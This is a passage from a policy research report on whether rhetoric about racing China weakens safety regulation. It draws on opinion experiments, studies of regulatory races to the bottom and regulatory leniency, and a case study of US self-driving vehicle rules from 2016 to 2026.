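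So a message can change support for regulating AI, at least when it warns of harm. But the changes in support were only about a fifth as large as the changes in belief. If race rhetoric worked similarly, it could convince many people that China was about to win but have little effect on their support for a safety rule. Even if the positive message's estimated effect is real, it would leave average support at about 37, still well on the side of regulation.

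Inferring the effect of race rhetoric from these numbers would be risky. The environmental messages were directly relevant to the regulation in question, whereas a warning about China concerns a different danger. Race rhetoric also doesn't fit well in either row of the table, because it supports AI development, like the positive message, but works by raising alarm, like the negative one.

### The missing experiment

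There appears to be no published experiment from 2024 to 2026 that randomly exposes members of the public or officials to the China argument, or to a more general argument about competitiveness, and then measures their support for domestic safety rules. This is a central gap because such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether the argument persuades.

In the closest study, researchers reminded a random selection of Chinese internet users of the competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. According to *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, the reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, probably because of nationalism. Rivalry can therefore make people more willing to give up some of their own protection, but this finding doesn't show whether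 they would also support removing a rule that protects everyone.

Rivalry can also increase demand for restrictions. In a pilot experiment reported in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu told 199 Americans about a technology and randomly varied who owned it. Participants rated whether the government should restrict or encourage its use, with higher scores meaning more encouragement. The average score for advanced technology was 3.5 when it was American and 2.6 when it belonged to a competitor. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people's response to rivalry depends on whose products the rule would cover. A voter who hears about the race with China might want looser rules for American cars and stricter ones for Chinese cars.

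The missing experiment would not be especially difficult to run. In *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations*, bin Oslan (2025) gave 3,281 US citizens vignettes about a potential conflict with China to study their support for civil liberties. A similar experiment on safety rules could describe one specific requirement, such as testing an AI model before release. One group would read only the description, a second would also read that the rule is costly, and a third would also read that it is costly and would let China get ahead. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of mentioning China from the effect of mentioning cost.

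By the standard formula, a study would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 75% to 70%. With 500 per group, roughly the size in the 2019 experiment, it would reliably detect only a fall of about eight points or more.

### Voters and officials

Even a well-designed experiment on the public would leave out the legislators and regulators who make the rules. They hear more from lobbyists and security officials than most voters do.

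Surveys of officials provide little evidence about the effect of race rhetoric, but they do give a baseline for officials' support for regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that local policymakers' support for AI regulation was higher in 2023 than in 2022, and lower among Republicans than among Democrats. The survey did not test the China argument, and local officials do not write national AI law.

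In December 2025, for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. They randomly varied whether each proposal prioritised safety or innovation, who would regulate, and at what level. Averaged over the other features, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that prioritised safety. The preference was strong in the United States but not statistically significant in China. It was also weaker among elites (people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs), who probably resemble senior officials more than the average voter does. If so, officials are less attached to safety rules to begin with, and less persuasion might be enough to change their minds.

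A stated preference also doesn't show how someone will vote. Someone who chooses safety over the race in a survey gives up nothing, and may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. The Human Artistry Campaign called AI guardrails and copyright "a vote-moving issue", but it has an interest in politicians believing that. The phrase "stricter rules for AI" is also vague. Much loosening happens through changes to exemptions, reporting duties and start dates, which few voters follow, so officials can make these changes without persuading the public.

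In 2026, President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony, explaining to reporters that "We're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the order he issued two weeks later set up government testing of powerful models 30 days before release, instead of 90. The testing was voluntary, so it was not a safety rule in the sense used here, and the reason he gave reporters may not be the real one. If it was, the race argument had to persuade only the president, and a poll of voters could not have detected its effect.

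## Statistical studies of rival governments, lobbying and regulators

Researchers have used inspection records, bank ratings and successive drafts of regulations to study what governments do when a rival loosens its rules, which opinion surveys cannot show. They test how much rules depend on rival governments, pressure from firms and the regulators themselves.

### How to detect a reaction to rivals

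An ordinary regression might explain how strictly a state enforces its pollution laws by that state's own features, such as its income, its unemployment rate and the party in power. A spatial regression adds the strictness of the state's rivals:

*E* = δ × (weighted average of rivals' *E*) + effects of the state's own features + error

Here *E* is a measure of enforcement, such as inspections per factory. If δ is 0.5, a state cuts its inspections by half as much as its rivals cut theirs, and if δ is zero, it doesn't respond to their cuts.

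The researcher has to decide which governments are rivals and how much weight to give each one. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, sorts 48 American states into eight economic regions and weights each rival by its population. Suppose a state has one rival with 6 million people and 0.4 inspections per factory, and another with 2 million people and 0.8 inspections per factory. The rivals' weighted average is (6 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.8) / 8 = 0.5 inspections per factory.

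Estimating δ is hard because rivals react to each other. If Ohio and Indiana each respond to the other, a correlation between their enforcement does not show which state influenced which. Konisky therefore first predicts each rival's enforcement from features such as its income, population density and urbanisation, and uses the prediction in place of the actual figure. This works only if Indiana's urbanisation affects Ohio's enforcement solely through Indiana's enforcement. A federal budget cut can also reduce inspections in every state at once and look like imitation, so Konisky allows for a separate national effect in each year.

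Even a reliable positive δ is not evidence of a race to the bottom, because states also produce one when they copy each other's improvements or learn of a hazard from their neighbours. The theory of the race to the bottom predicts, more specifically, that a state will follow laxer rivals and ignore stricter ones.

### Pollution and mining in the American states

American environmental law is well suited to this kind of test because the federal government sets the standards and the states do most of the enforcement. In 2003, state agencies carried out 96% of inspections under the Clean Water Act. Any loosening in these data therefore reflects weaker enforcement of unchanged rules.

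*Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) studied how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous-waste laws each year from 1985 to 2000. States clearly reacted to the states they competed with for investment, but not in the asymmetric way that race-to-the-bottom theory predicts. The article is based on Konisky's doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, which found that some states weakened their enforcement in response to competition and others strengthened it.

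The evidence from surface mining was different. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, compared each state's enforcement with the average of its regional competitors. States adjusted only when they were stricter than their competitors, the pattern expected in a race to the bottom. A third study, by Fredriksson and Millimet, examined manufacturers' spending on pollution control and found the reverse. According to Konisky's summary, states responded to competitors that had started out stricter but not to those that had started out laxer.

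In a later joint paper, *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods examined 35 years of surface-mining and air-pollution enforcement and found robust evidence of the downward pattern. For air pollution, this result deserves more weight than the 2007 one because it covers about twice as many years, but the paper does not revisit water or hazardous waste. For mining, the downward pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. States have rivals whoever is president, so competition alone cannot explain the difference. Possible explanations include weaker federal supervision and a change in what state officials were hearing from Washington.

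Competition also seems to affect the text of the law. Many states have passed "no more stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, compared when states adopted them and how broad they were, and concluded that economic competition between states drove the spread of these laws.

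The estimated reactions can be large. In his paper on susceptibility, Konisky asked whether states with more to lose reacted more. In half of the tests that split states by the size of their economy, only the states with smaller economies reacted. When their rivals' enforcement fell by 10%, their own fell by 7% to 14%. The upper end is hard to take literally, because if every state reacted more than one for one, each round of cuts would be bigger than the last and enforcement would collapse.

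The same paper also bears on companies' threats to leave. Companies with low fixed costs can move their plants cheaply, so states with many such companies should take the threat most seriously. But these states did not react to their rivals in any of Konisky's six tests, while the states whose factories were hardest to move reacted in five. Konisky suggests that states less exposed to competition may be freer to join a race to the top. Officials may also respond to a general belief about competition, whatever their state's real exposure, though the paper did not measure their beliefs.

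In a separate survey by Konisky, almost half of the senior state environmental officials thought that enforcement was an important factor when companies chose where to build. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, an article based on the survey, reports that state regulators are sensitive to the effects of their decisions on industry. Regulators would need this sensitivity to be persuaded by talk of lost business, but the findings do not show that such talk caused their beliefs.

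### Labour standards across countries

Race rhetoric is usually about foreign countries, so evidence from American states may not apply. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, applied spatial regression to 135 countries over 17 years and found that countries tended to cut their labour standards when other countries cut theirs. The link was stronger for enforcement than for laws. Their index covers rights to form unions, bargain and strike but not working conditions, so it provides little direct evidence about safety rules.

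In a 2011 working paper, Davies and Vadlamannati estimated the size of the effect in 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. They gave more weight to rivals with larger economies, assuming that governments pay more attention to them. If all other countries lowered their score by one point, a country lowered its own by 0.41 points. A typical fall in rivals' standards (one standard deviation, or 2.4 points) therefore led to a fall of about one point, or 3.8% of the average score of 25.7.

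Because every country reacts to the others, an initial change grows. If an outside event pushed every country down by one point, the first round of reactions would add 0.41 points, the next 0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.17, and so on, towards a total of 1/(1 − 0.41) ≈ 1.7 points, including the original one. This total leaves out further effects in later years. The reactions do pull countries down, but they fade out well before countries reach the bottom.

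Countries with already low standards competed hardest, with an estimated fall of 5.1%, compared with 3.8% in the full sample. With economies weighted by size, the working paper found a clear reaction in the enforcement of labour rights but none in the laws, so a study that counted only statutes would miss it. Davies and Vadlamannati suspect that governments pass laws to look respectable and then let firms ignore them.

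A serious weakness of the estimate is that labour rights were declining across the whole sample, and a common decline can look like mutual reaction. The usual remedy is a separate effect for each year, which Konisky used. When Davies and Vadlamannati tried it, their coefficient went from 0.41 to −5.8, which would mean that countries react strongly in the opposite direction. They argue that the negative figure is an artefact, because a country is left out of its own rivals' average, so in any one year a country with strong rights automatically faces a lower average than a country with weak rights. Their arithmetic is right, but the study still lacks a good way to remove shocks that hit all countries in the same year. Their best reply is that laws and enforcement both declined, but only enforcement showed a consistent reaction to rivals, so the shared decline is unlikely to explain the whole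 result.

Im and McLaren (2021) are more doubtful. In their model, stronger labour rights can only deter multinational companies, which should favour a race to the bottom. But such rights also move income from foreign firms to local workers, and the overall effect of globalisation on standards is ambiguous. Their preliminary data showed no strong effect either way.

Economists disagree about whether weak labour standards attract investment, but Davies and Vadlamannati, like Vogel and Kagan, note that a mistaken belief that they do could still lead politicians to lower standards.

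### Whose comments change a rule

Before a US agency issues a rule, it normally publishes a draft and invites public comments. Researchers can then compare the draft, the comments and the final rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006) did this for more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses had an important influence on the final rules, and that influence was greater when businesses sent a larger share of the comments.

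Later work examines the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews important rules before agencies publish them. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New research affirms that corporate interest lobbying at OIRA holds sway*, Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much the text of rules changed during OIRA review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied OIRA, but not when only public interest groups did.

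Firms know things about their products that an agency may not, so business influence may reflect learning rather than capture. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic substances. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments, which an agency must answer if its rule is to survive in court. An agency with more experts of its own would depend less on those comments, so some apparent lobbying power may be a shortage of regulatory capacity. Business influence also does not always loosen rules, since some incumbents want strict rules for their competitors.

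Groups other than businesses sometimes lobby successfully. The Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy* discusses research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of diverse organisations. That fits the idea that race rhetoric could work by bringing security hawks and cost-conscious companies together, though Dwidar's finding is about who joins a coalition, not the argument that unites it.

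Race rhetoric may also reach agencies through politicians, since members of Congress are among its main users. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that lobbying coalitions had more success when they mobilised more members of Congress, and that legislators sided disproportionately with private interests such as business-led coalitions. *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* links companies' campaign contributions to weaker environmental enforcement and lower penalties. But a coalition that expects to win may also find it easier to recruit politicians, in which case their support is partly a result of its good prospects and not the cause of its success.

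All of these studies may understate the power of lobbying. Much lobbying takes place before an agency writes a draft, when a group can persuade it to leave out a requirement or not to start on a rule at all. Comparing drafts with final texts misses this early influence.

### The same bank under two examiners

The best evidence on regulators comes from American banking. A lenient regulator is hard to tell from one with healthy banks, especially when banks can choose who supervises them. In 2007, for example, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and moved to a different federal supervisor after its existing supervisors became more critical of its property appraisals and riskier loans. Simply comparing the banks under each regulator would not separate the regulator's standards from the kind of bank those standards attract.

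*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem. Banks with a state charter answer to both a state banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A 1994 law allowed the state and federal agencies to alternate inspections, 12 or 18 months apart. The interval depends on the bank's size, and the bank's financial health doesn't affect which agency inspects it next.

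Both examiners apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). The rating covers capital, loan quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. It affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may open branches or merge. Agarwal and colleagues measured how each bank's rating changed when its examiner changed, using data from 1996 to 2010. Over many rotations, there is no reason for a bank to be in worse shape whenever the federal examiner arrives.

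Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners, making 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, but only 45% of upgrades. A bank's rating worsened on average after federal inspections and partly recovered after state ones. The gap was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. It hardly changed when the economists accounted for the bank's profits, size and capital.

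The banks also changed their behaviour. Under federal examiners they held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, but their lending did not grow more slowly. Some began to adjust their books in the two quarters before a federal inspection. If they were preparing for the stricter examiner, the true difference in standards is larger than the difference in ratings.

States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners also had more bank failures. A bank was about 40% more likely to end up in severe distress when the gap between its harsher federal rating and its state rating was one standard deviation larger. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about this evidence because lenient examiners were not assigned to states at random and the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero.

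They also looked at what happened when the rotation began. Before then, both regulators oversaw the bank in every cycle, and the change was meant to spare banks the burden of two examinations. Compared with similar banks whose supervision stayed the same, the rotating banks got better ratings and held slightly less equity. The reform therefore made supervision more lenient without changing any standard that banks had to meet. Officials who promise to streamline a safety rule may likewise loosen it, even if they only mean to remove duplicate work.

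Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for why state examiners were softer, which they called control, confusion and corruption. Control means that state officials want to protect the local economy. Confusion means that they lack the money or skill to do the job well. Corruption includes the "revolving door", where examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for one. The table gives the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation difference.

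| Feature of the state | How much softer state examiners were, relative to federal ones |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | About 50% |
| Slower growth in house prices | About 20% |
| Fewer examiners who later found jobs in finance | About 25% |
| Smaller share of the budget spent on training | About 10% |
| Fewer examiners per bank, or a smaller budget relative to bank assets | No clear link |
| More corruption convictions, or a worse integrity ranking | No clear link |

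Local economic concerns had the largest effect. When the local economy was weak, state examiners eased off more than federal examiners did with the same banks, so economic damage to the banks does not explain the difference. Resources also mattered, though the skill of the staff mattered more than their number. States with more experienced examiners were stricter. An agency with many staff could therefore still be lenient if it did not train or keep them.

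The evidence against the revolving door is weaker than it first appears. The economists used online CVs to measure the share of examiners who later found jobs in finance. Lenient states had a lower share, whereas the revolving-door theory predicts a higher one. But the economists also use this share to measure examiners' quality, on the grounds that good examiners get hired. If both ideas are right, a high share could reflect ambition, which would make examiners more lenient, as well as skill, which would make them stricter. The two effects can't be separated using the share alone. State examiners were also about 30% more lenient with larger banks, which fits all three explanations because large banks pay higher fees to state regulators, employ more people and are harder to understand.

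In the first version of the study, issued in 2012, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. But in the version published in 2014, they found no support for explanations based on self-interest, including the revolving door, and linked leniency to local economic conditions and "to some extent" to resources. State regulators disputed the research, and their professional association, CSBS (2012), sent comments on the first version. Two of the study's four economists worked at Federal Reserve banks, and the Federal Reserve was one of the tougher examiners in the study. This is a reason to replicate the work, although the fixed rotation of examiners leaves little scope for choosing a convenient comparison.

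The unemployment result is the most suggestive for the question of race rhetoric. State examiners enforced a rule less strictly because they worried about the local economy, and they eased enforcement most when that worry was greatest. Race rhetoric appeals to a similar worry, but the examiners may have felt theirs without hearing any such rhetoric.

### Where speech is missing

These studies mostly measure competition, lobbying or capacity rather than what anyone said about a rival. In a spatial regression, the coefficient δ is the same whether a governor has warned for months about losing factories to Ohio or an official has quietly noticed them leaving. The research on comments comes closer because it examines texts, but its main findings group them by sender rather than by argument.

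Researchers already have the tools for a more direct test. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) use plagiarism-detection software on comments from 2000 to 2016 to measure how much of a group's proposed wording ends up in the final rule. Researchers could mark which of these comments invoke a foreign rival, then check whether agencies adopt more wording from them than from comments in which similar firms request similar changes on grounds of cost. The comparison could mislead if lobbyists mention China only when they expect officials to be receptive. Comparing rules from just before and just after a sudden surge in talk about China would help, if nothing else changed at the same time.

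The industries studied are also old. Coal mines, factories and small-town banks have decades of inspection records, and their regulators know roughly what can go wrong. For a new technology, the government may still be writing the rule, and nobody may have good figures on the hazard. Officials then have less evidence to weigh against a warning about a rival, which could make them easier to persuade than a bank examiner who has the loan records. But the fear of blame that Carpenter describes could equally make them more cautious.

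## Self-driving vehicles in the United States and China

Federal rules on self-driving cars are a useful case because one American agency has handled similar requests under Barack Obama, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Trump again. Politicians talked constantly about China in some of those years and hardly mentioned it in others. China has meanwhile written its own rules.

### What federal law requires of a car

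The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards and can sell new models without government approval. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. States license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law, so California decides whether robotaxis may carry passengers in San Francisco.

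No federal vehicle standard covers how well a computer drives. A company that puts its driving system into an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals, as the robotaxi company Waymo has done, needs no permission from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A company that leaves out the controls usually needs an exemption, because several standards assume a human driver. To get one, it typically has to show that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies, and NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest. By statute, a manufacturer with an exemption on the safety ground can sell at most 2,500 exempt vehicles a year, and each exemption lasts no more than two years.

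Engineers grade automation by level. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the system drives and a human must take over when asked. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi, needs no human driver within the area and conditions it was designed for.

### Voluntary guidance and a failed bill

The Obama administration issued the first federal policy on automated vehicles in September 2016. METRO Magazine's *U.S. DOT issues policy for testing, deployment of automated vehicles* (2016) reported that the policy set out the department's expectations of manufacturers in a 15-point safety assessment. Compliance was voluntary, as it was with the shorter guidance that the first Trump administration issued as a replacement a year later. The first important binding order came in June 2021, when NHTSA under Biden required companies to report crashes.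 In March 2022 the agency completed a rule, proposed under Trump, that adapted occupant protection standards to vehicles without a steering wheel. Officials under Trump and Biden were therefore rewriting driver-based standards years before Duffy spoke of a race with China.

Congress nearly went much further in 2017. The SELF DRIVE Act would have raised the cap on exempt vehicles in stages from 2,500 to 100,000 a year, and barred states from regulating the design and performance of automated vehicles. A House committee approved it 54–0, and the full House passed it that September without a recorded vote. The bill left out heavy trucks, as the Teamsters union had wanted.

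The Senate's version, the AV START Act, also passed committee easily but never reached a vote of the full Senate. Five Democratic senators, including Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal and Ed Markey, objected to its safety provisions, and the sponsors could not pass it quickly without their consent. Trial lawyers wanted limits on contracts that force injured passengers into private arbitration. The sponsors tried to attach the bill to other legislation until it lapsed at the end of 2018.

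In 2017 supporters talked about American leadership, but they argued mainly that the technology would prevent road deaths and that companies could not cope with a patchwork of state laws. China became more prominent later. In July 2023 the title of a House subcommittee hearing on self-driving legislation ended with the words "Beating China". The bill's two main sponsors had introduced similar legislation in 2020 and 2021 without success, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

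The legislation therefore got furthest when race rhetoric was mildest. But the parties had since grown further apart, and in October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The rhetoric may have kept the bill under consideration despite these changes, but it was not enough to pass it.

### The 2025 framework, item by item

Since Duffy announced the framework on 24 April 2025, NHTSA has made or proposed changes, some of which remove much more protection than others.

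One change, which took effect the same day, opened NHTSA's quick exemption route for research and demonstration vehicles to those built in the United States. The regulations had previously covered only imports, and the agency exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles this way from 2016 to 2025, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The change loosened the rules by making more vehicles eligible, but it also removed a disadvantage of building in the United States that had little to do with safety. Of all the changes, this one best fits the stated aim of competitiveness, although the old rule favoured anyone who built abroad, not Chinese companies in particular.

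Crash reporting rules became less demanding in June 2025. When several companies are involved in the same crash, they no longer all have to report it, and a company with no crashes no longer has to file a monthly report. These changes only remove paperwork, but others reduce or delay the information the agency receives. For example, companies have more time to report serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle needed towing.

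The reporting duty is only slightly looser than it was. NHTSA says that companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before, and that the others seldom led to follow-up. Between June and the end of 2025, it received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its contacts with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

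The framework's best-known beneficiary is Zoox, an Amazon-owned robotaxi company whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox had nevertheless certified that the vehicle met federal standards, and NHTSA was investigating that claim. In August 2025, NHTSA gave Zoox the first demonstration exemption for an American-built vehicle and closed the investigation, on condition that the company remove or cover its statements of compliance. Duffy said "America – not China" would drive the technology forward.

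The demonstration exemption did not allow Zoox to charge for rides. Zoox needed the general exemption with the cap of 2,500 to do that, and NHTSA (2026) granted it one from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Nuro, which makes delivery robots, had received a general exemption in 2020, but Zoox was the first company to get one for a robotaxi. Zoox's exemption covers parts of eight standards, on windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impact, glazing and crash protection.

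Wipers matter little in a vehicle that nobody drives by looking through the windscreen, but brakes matter a great deal. NHTSA has to assess whether the vehicle stops at least as well as a car with a brake pedal, though not whether the computer brakes at the right moment. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* quotes NHTSA's acknowledgement in the ruling that no performance requirements exist for a driving system that replaces a human, and that the agency cannot impose a higher level of safety when it decides on an exemption.

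NHTSA did make Zoox's exemption subject to continuing oversight. The authorisation is based on what Zoox's system can do now, and the agency can change the terms as the technology develops or problems appear. In the past, NHTSA rarely attached terms to such exemptions, and those it did attach stayed fixed for the life of the vehicle.

Some of the other changes mainly speed up procedure. New guidance lists the information NHTSA needs from applicants, so that the agency has fewer follow-up questions. A further rule, described in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, goes beyond procedure by letting exemptions cover vehicles built before the exemption began. That should help Zoox move its 105 demonstration vehicles into paid service.

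NHTSA has also proposed changes to the standards themselves. Vehicles without manual controls would no longer need a gear display, or the wipers and defrosters that let a driver see out. The tyre placard that now goes on the "driver's side" would go on the left. The brake standard would no longer require a pedal or hand control, but required stopping distances would stay the same. Each change on its own is an adaptation, because the equipment it drops has no use without a driver.

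The combined effect of these rule changes could be larger. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes updating the standards. A robotaxi without pedals would then comply with the rules, so it would not be subject to the cap of 2,500 vehicles or the special oversight that come with an exemption. Tesla is relying on such changes for its Cybercab and has not sought an exemption, according to Axios. If the equipment rules change before a standard for driving performance exists, the federal government will have less control over these vehicles than it now has over Zoox's.

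NHTSA began work on a performance standard in March 2026. The Office of Management and Budget lists it as a plan to identify the driving skills that automated vehicles need and to develop objective, repeatable tests for them. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants to finish before Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The standard would clearly tighten regulation, since it would be the first federal standard for how well a vehicle drives itself.

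In June 2026, NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme for automated vehicles that the Biden administration had proposed in its last days. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the agency cited industry comments suggesting that few companies would join, and comments from safety advocates who thought a voluntary programme was not enough. Withdrawing AV STEP did not loosen a safety rule, because nobody ever had to comply with it.

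| Change | Stage in late 2026 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration exemptions for US-built vehicles | In force since April 2025 | Loosening |
| Fewer and later crash reports | In force since June 2025 | Partly loosening, partly less paperwork |
| Zoox's demonstration exemption | Granted August 2025 | Loosening for one company |
| Zoox's commercial exemption | In force until July 2028 | Loosening for one company, with continuing oversight |
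| Guidance for exemption applicants | Interim version in use | Faster procedure |
| Exemptions for vehicles already built | Interim rule announced July 2026 | Slight loosening |
| Standards on wipers, gear displays, placards and brake controls | Proposed | Adaptation, though it could end the need for capped exemptions |
| Standard for driving performance | Early preparation | Tightening |
| AV STEP | Withdrawn June 2026 | No binding rule changed |

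### Bills in Congress

Only Congress can raise the cap of 2,500. In January 2026 a House subcommittee considered a draft Motor Vehicle Modernization Act that would have raised it to 90,000 and allowed exemptions to last five years. If NHTSA failed to decide on an application within a year, the exemption would take effect automatically. Brooks (2026), who directs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the subcommittee that this would happen whether or not the manufacturer had shown its vehicle to be safe.

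The subcommittee also considered a new SELF DRIVE Act. The bill would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system is safe. States and cities could then no longer regulate many aspects of the vehicle. Brooks called the safety case a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued for national standards on the grounds that other countries were racing to dominate the technology and America must lead.

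The subcommittee advanced the bill on 10 February by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. Smart Cities Dive attributes the opposition to concerns about overriding state law and about weak data reporting. Nine years earlier, the full committee had approved the first SELF DRIVE Act unanimously.

Driverless trucks have done better in Congress. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that on 22 May another House committee voted 62–2 for a transport funding bill that includes the first federal framework for them. Manufacturers would have to show that a truck drives at least as safely as a human, and a person would have to be on board any vehicle carrying hazardous materials or mainly children. The industry largely supported the framework even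 though it adds binding requirements, probably because it offers one set of rules across state lines.

The broader SELF DRIVE Act has not advanced in the same way. According to Peters and colleagues, the committee responsible for car safety approved a Motor Vehicle Modernization Act without major provisions on automated vehicles. In a letter on 22 July, Duffy asked Congress to lift the caps and create a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws. According to Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, he also called for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing in the letter.

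None of this had become law by the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won the House. Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that Rick Larsen, the likely new chair of the committee behind the transport bill, does not intend to start from scratch. The truck framework may therefore survive. For now, the cap remains 2,500.

Restrictions on Chinese products attract broader support. A bill to ban connected Chinese vehicles was heading for a House vote in early December 2026, and its Senate co-sponsor, Bernie Moreno, said it had "massive support" there (Claims Journal, *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says*, 2026). But Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had warned in July that the bill needed substantial revision (Li, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, 2026).

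Tariffs and technology restrictions keep Chinese cars out of the United States, so American robotaxi companies face almost no Chinese competition at home. Looser American rules would help them against Chinese rivals mainly by giving them the scale and experience to compete in other countries. If competition with China were the only motive for loosening the rules, one would expect more attention to foreign markets.

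### Industry, unions and trial lawyers

The industry wanted many of these changes before Duffy's speech. RealClearPolicy's *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), published two weeks before Trump returned to office, listed what the industry wanted from Washington, including permission to mount warning beacons on the cabs of driverless trucks. Existing rules rely on a driver to get out and place warning devices around a stopped truck.

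Under Biden, the federal trucking regulator refused to exempt Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, from those rules. Aurora sued. In January 2026 the same regulator gave it a temporary waiver, which other operators can also use. Aurora's request was much the same, and a stopped truck was no less dangerous in 2026 than in 2024, so the change of administration probably mattered more than new evidence. It is still unclear whether race rhetoric helped, because the industry was already presenting its requests as a way to secure American leadership.

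NHTSA's delay of new seat-belt warnings makes a better comparison because it has no apparent connection to China. In April 2026 the agency postponed the warnings until September 2028, two years later than planned for front seats and one year later for rear seats. Carmakers had asked for more time. According to Covington, the agency's reasons were regulatory relief and possible disruption to the car market. Trump has also ordered agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulation. Under these conditions, NHTSA would probably have eased some rules on automated vehicles even if nobody had mentioned China.

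Companies did not get everything they wanted. In December 2024 Reuters reported that Trump's transition team had recommended abolishing the crash-reporting order. Tesla opposed the order, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been one of Trump's biggest donors. NHTSA shortened the order instead of abolishing it, and now plans to make it a permanent regulation.

Opponents also have interests at stake. The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, is a federation of unions whose members include public transit workers. In *Zoox Petition for Exemption TTD Comments* (2026), it argued on safety grounds that passengers might be trapped after a failure, that hackers might interfere with the controls, and that Zoox had not clearly defined where and when its vehicles could operate. The federation wanted NHTSA to write enforceable standards for all automated vehicles instead of "governing by exemption".

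*Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (Carney, 2026) called the industry that profits from accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Lawyers do have money at stake, and forced arbitration was disputed in 2018 and again in 2026, but it was only one of several objections. Brooks also complained that the SELF DRIVE Act would remove state protections without requiring a single federal safety standard in their place.

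The Zoox application also had supporters with no obvious financial stake, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and organisations for blind and disabled people. They had reasons to want driverless cars whether or not China was ahead.

Crenshaw (2026) made the race argument in the Zoox case, in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw argued that China leads in miles driven, rides and vehicles in operation, and that the United States could lose its technological leadership. Crenshaw asked NHTSA to consider this as part of the public interest, after it had settled the safety questions. The statute leaves room for the argument under "public interest", a term broad enough to include competition with China, but not in the safety comparison.

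The official summary, NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, bases the decision on the safety comparison and does not mention China. This is only weak evidence that concern about China did not influence the decision, because an agency that might have to defend its decision in court would write the summary that way whatever had persuaded its officials.

### Fewer regulators

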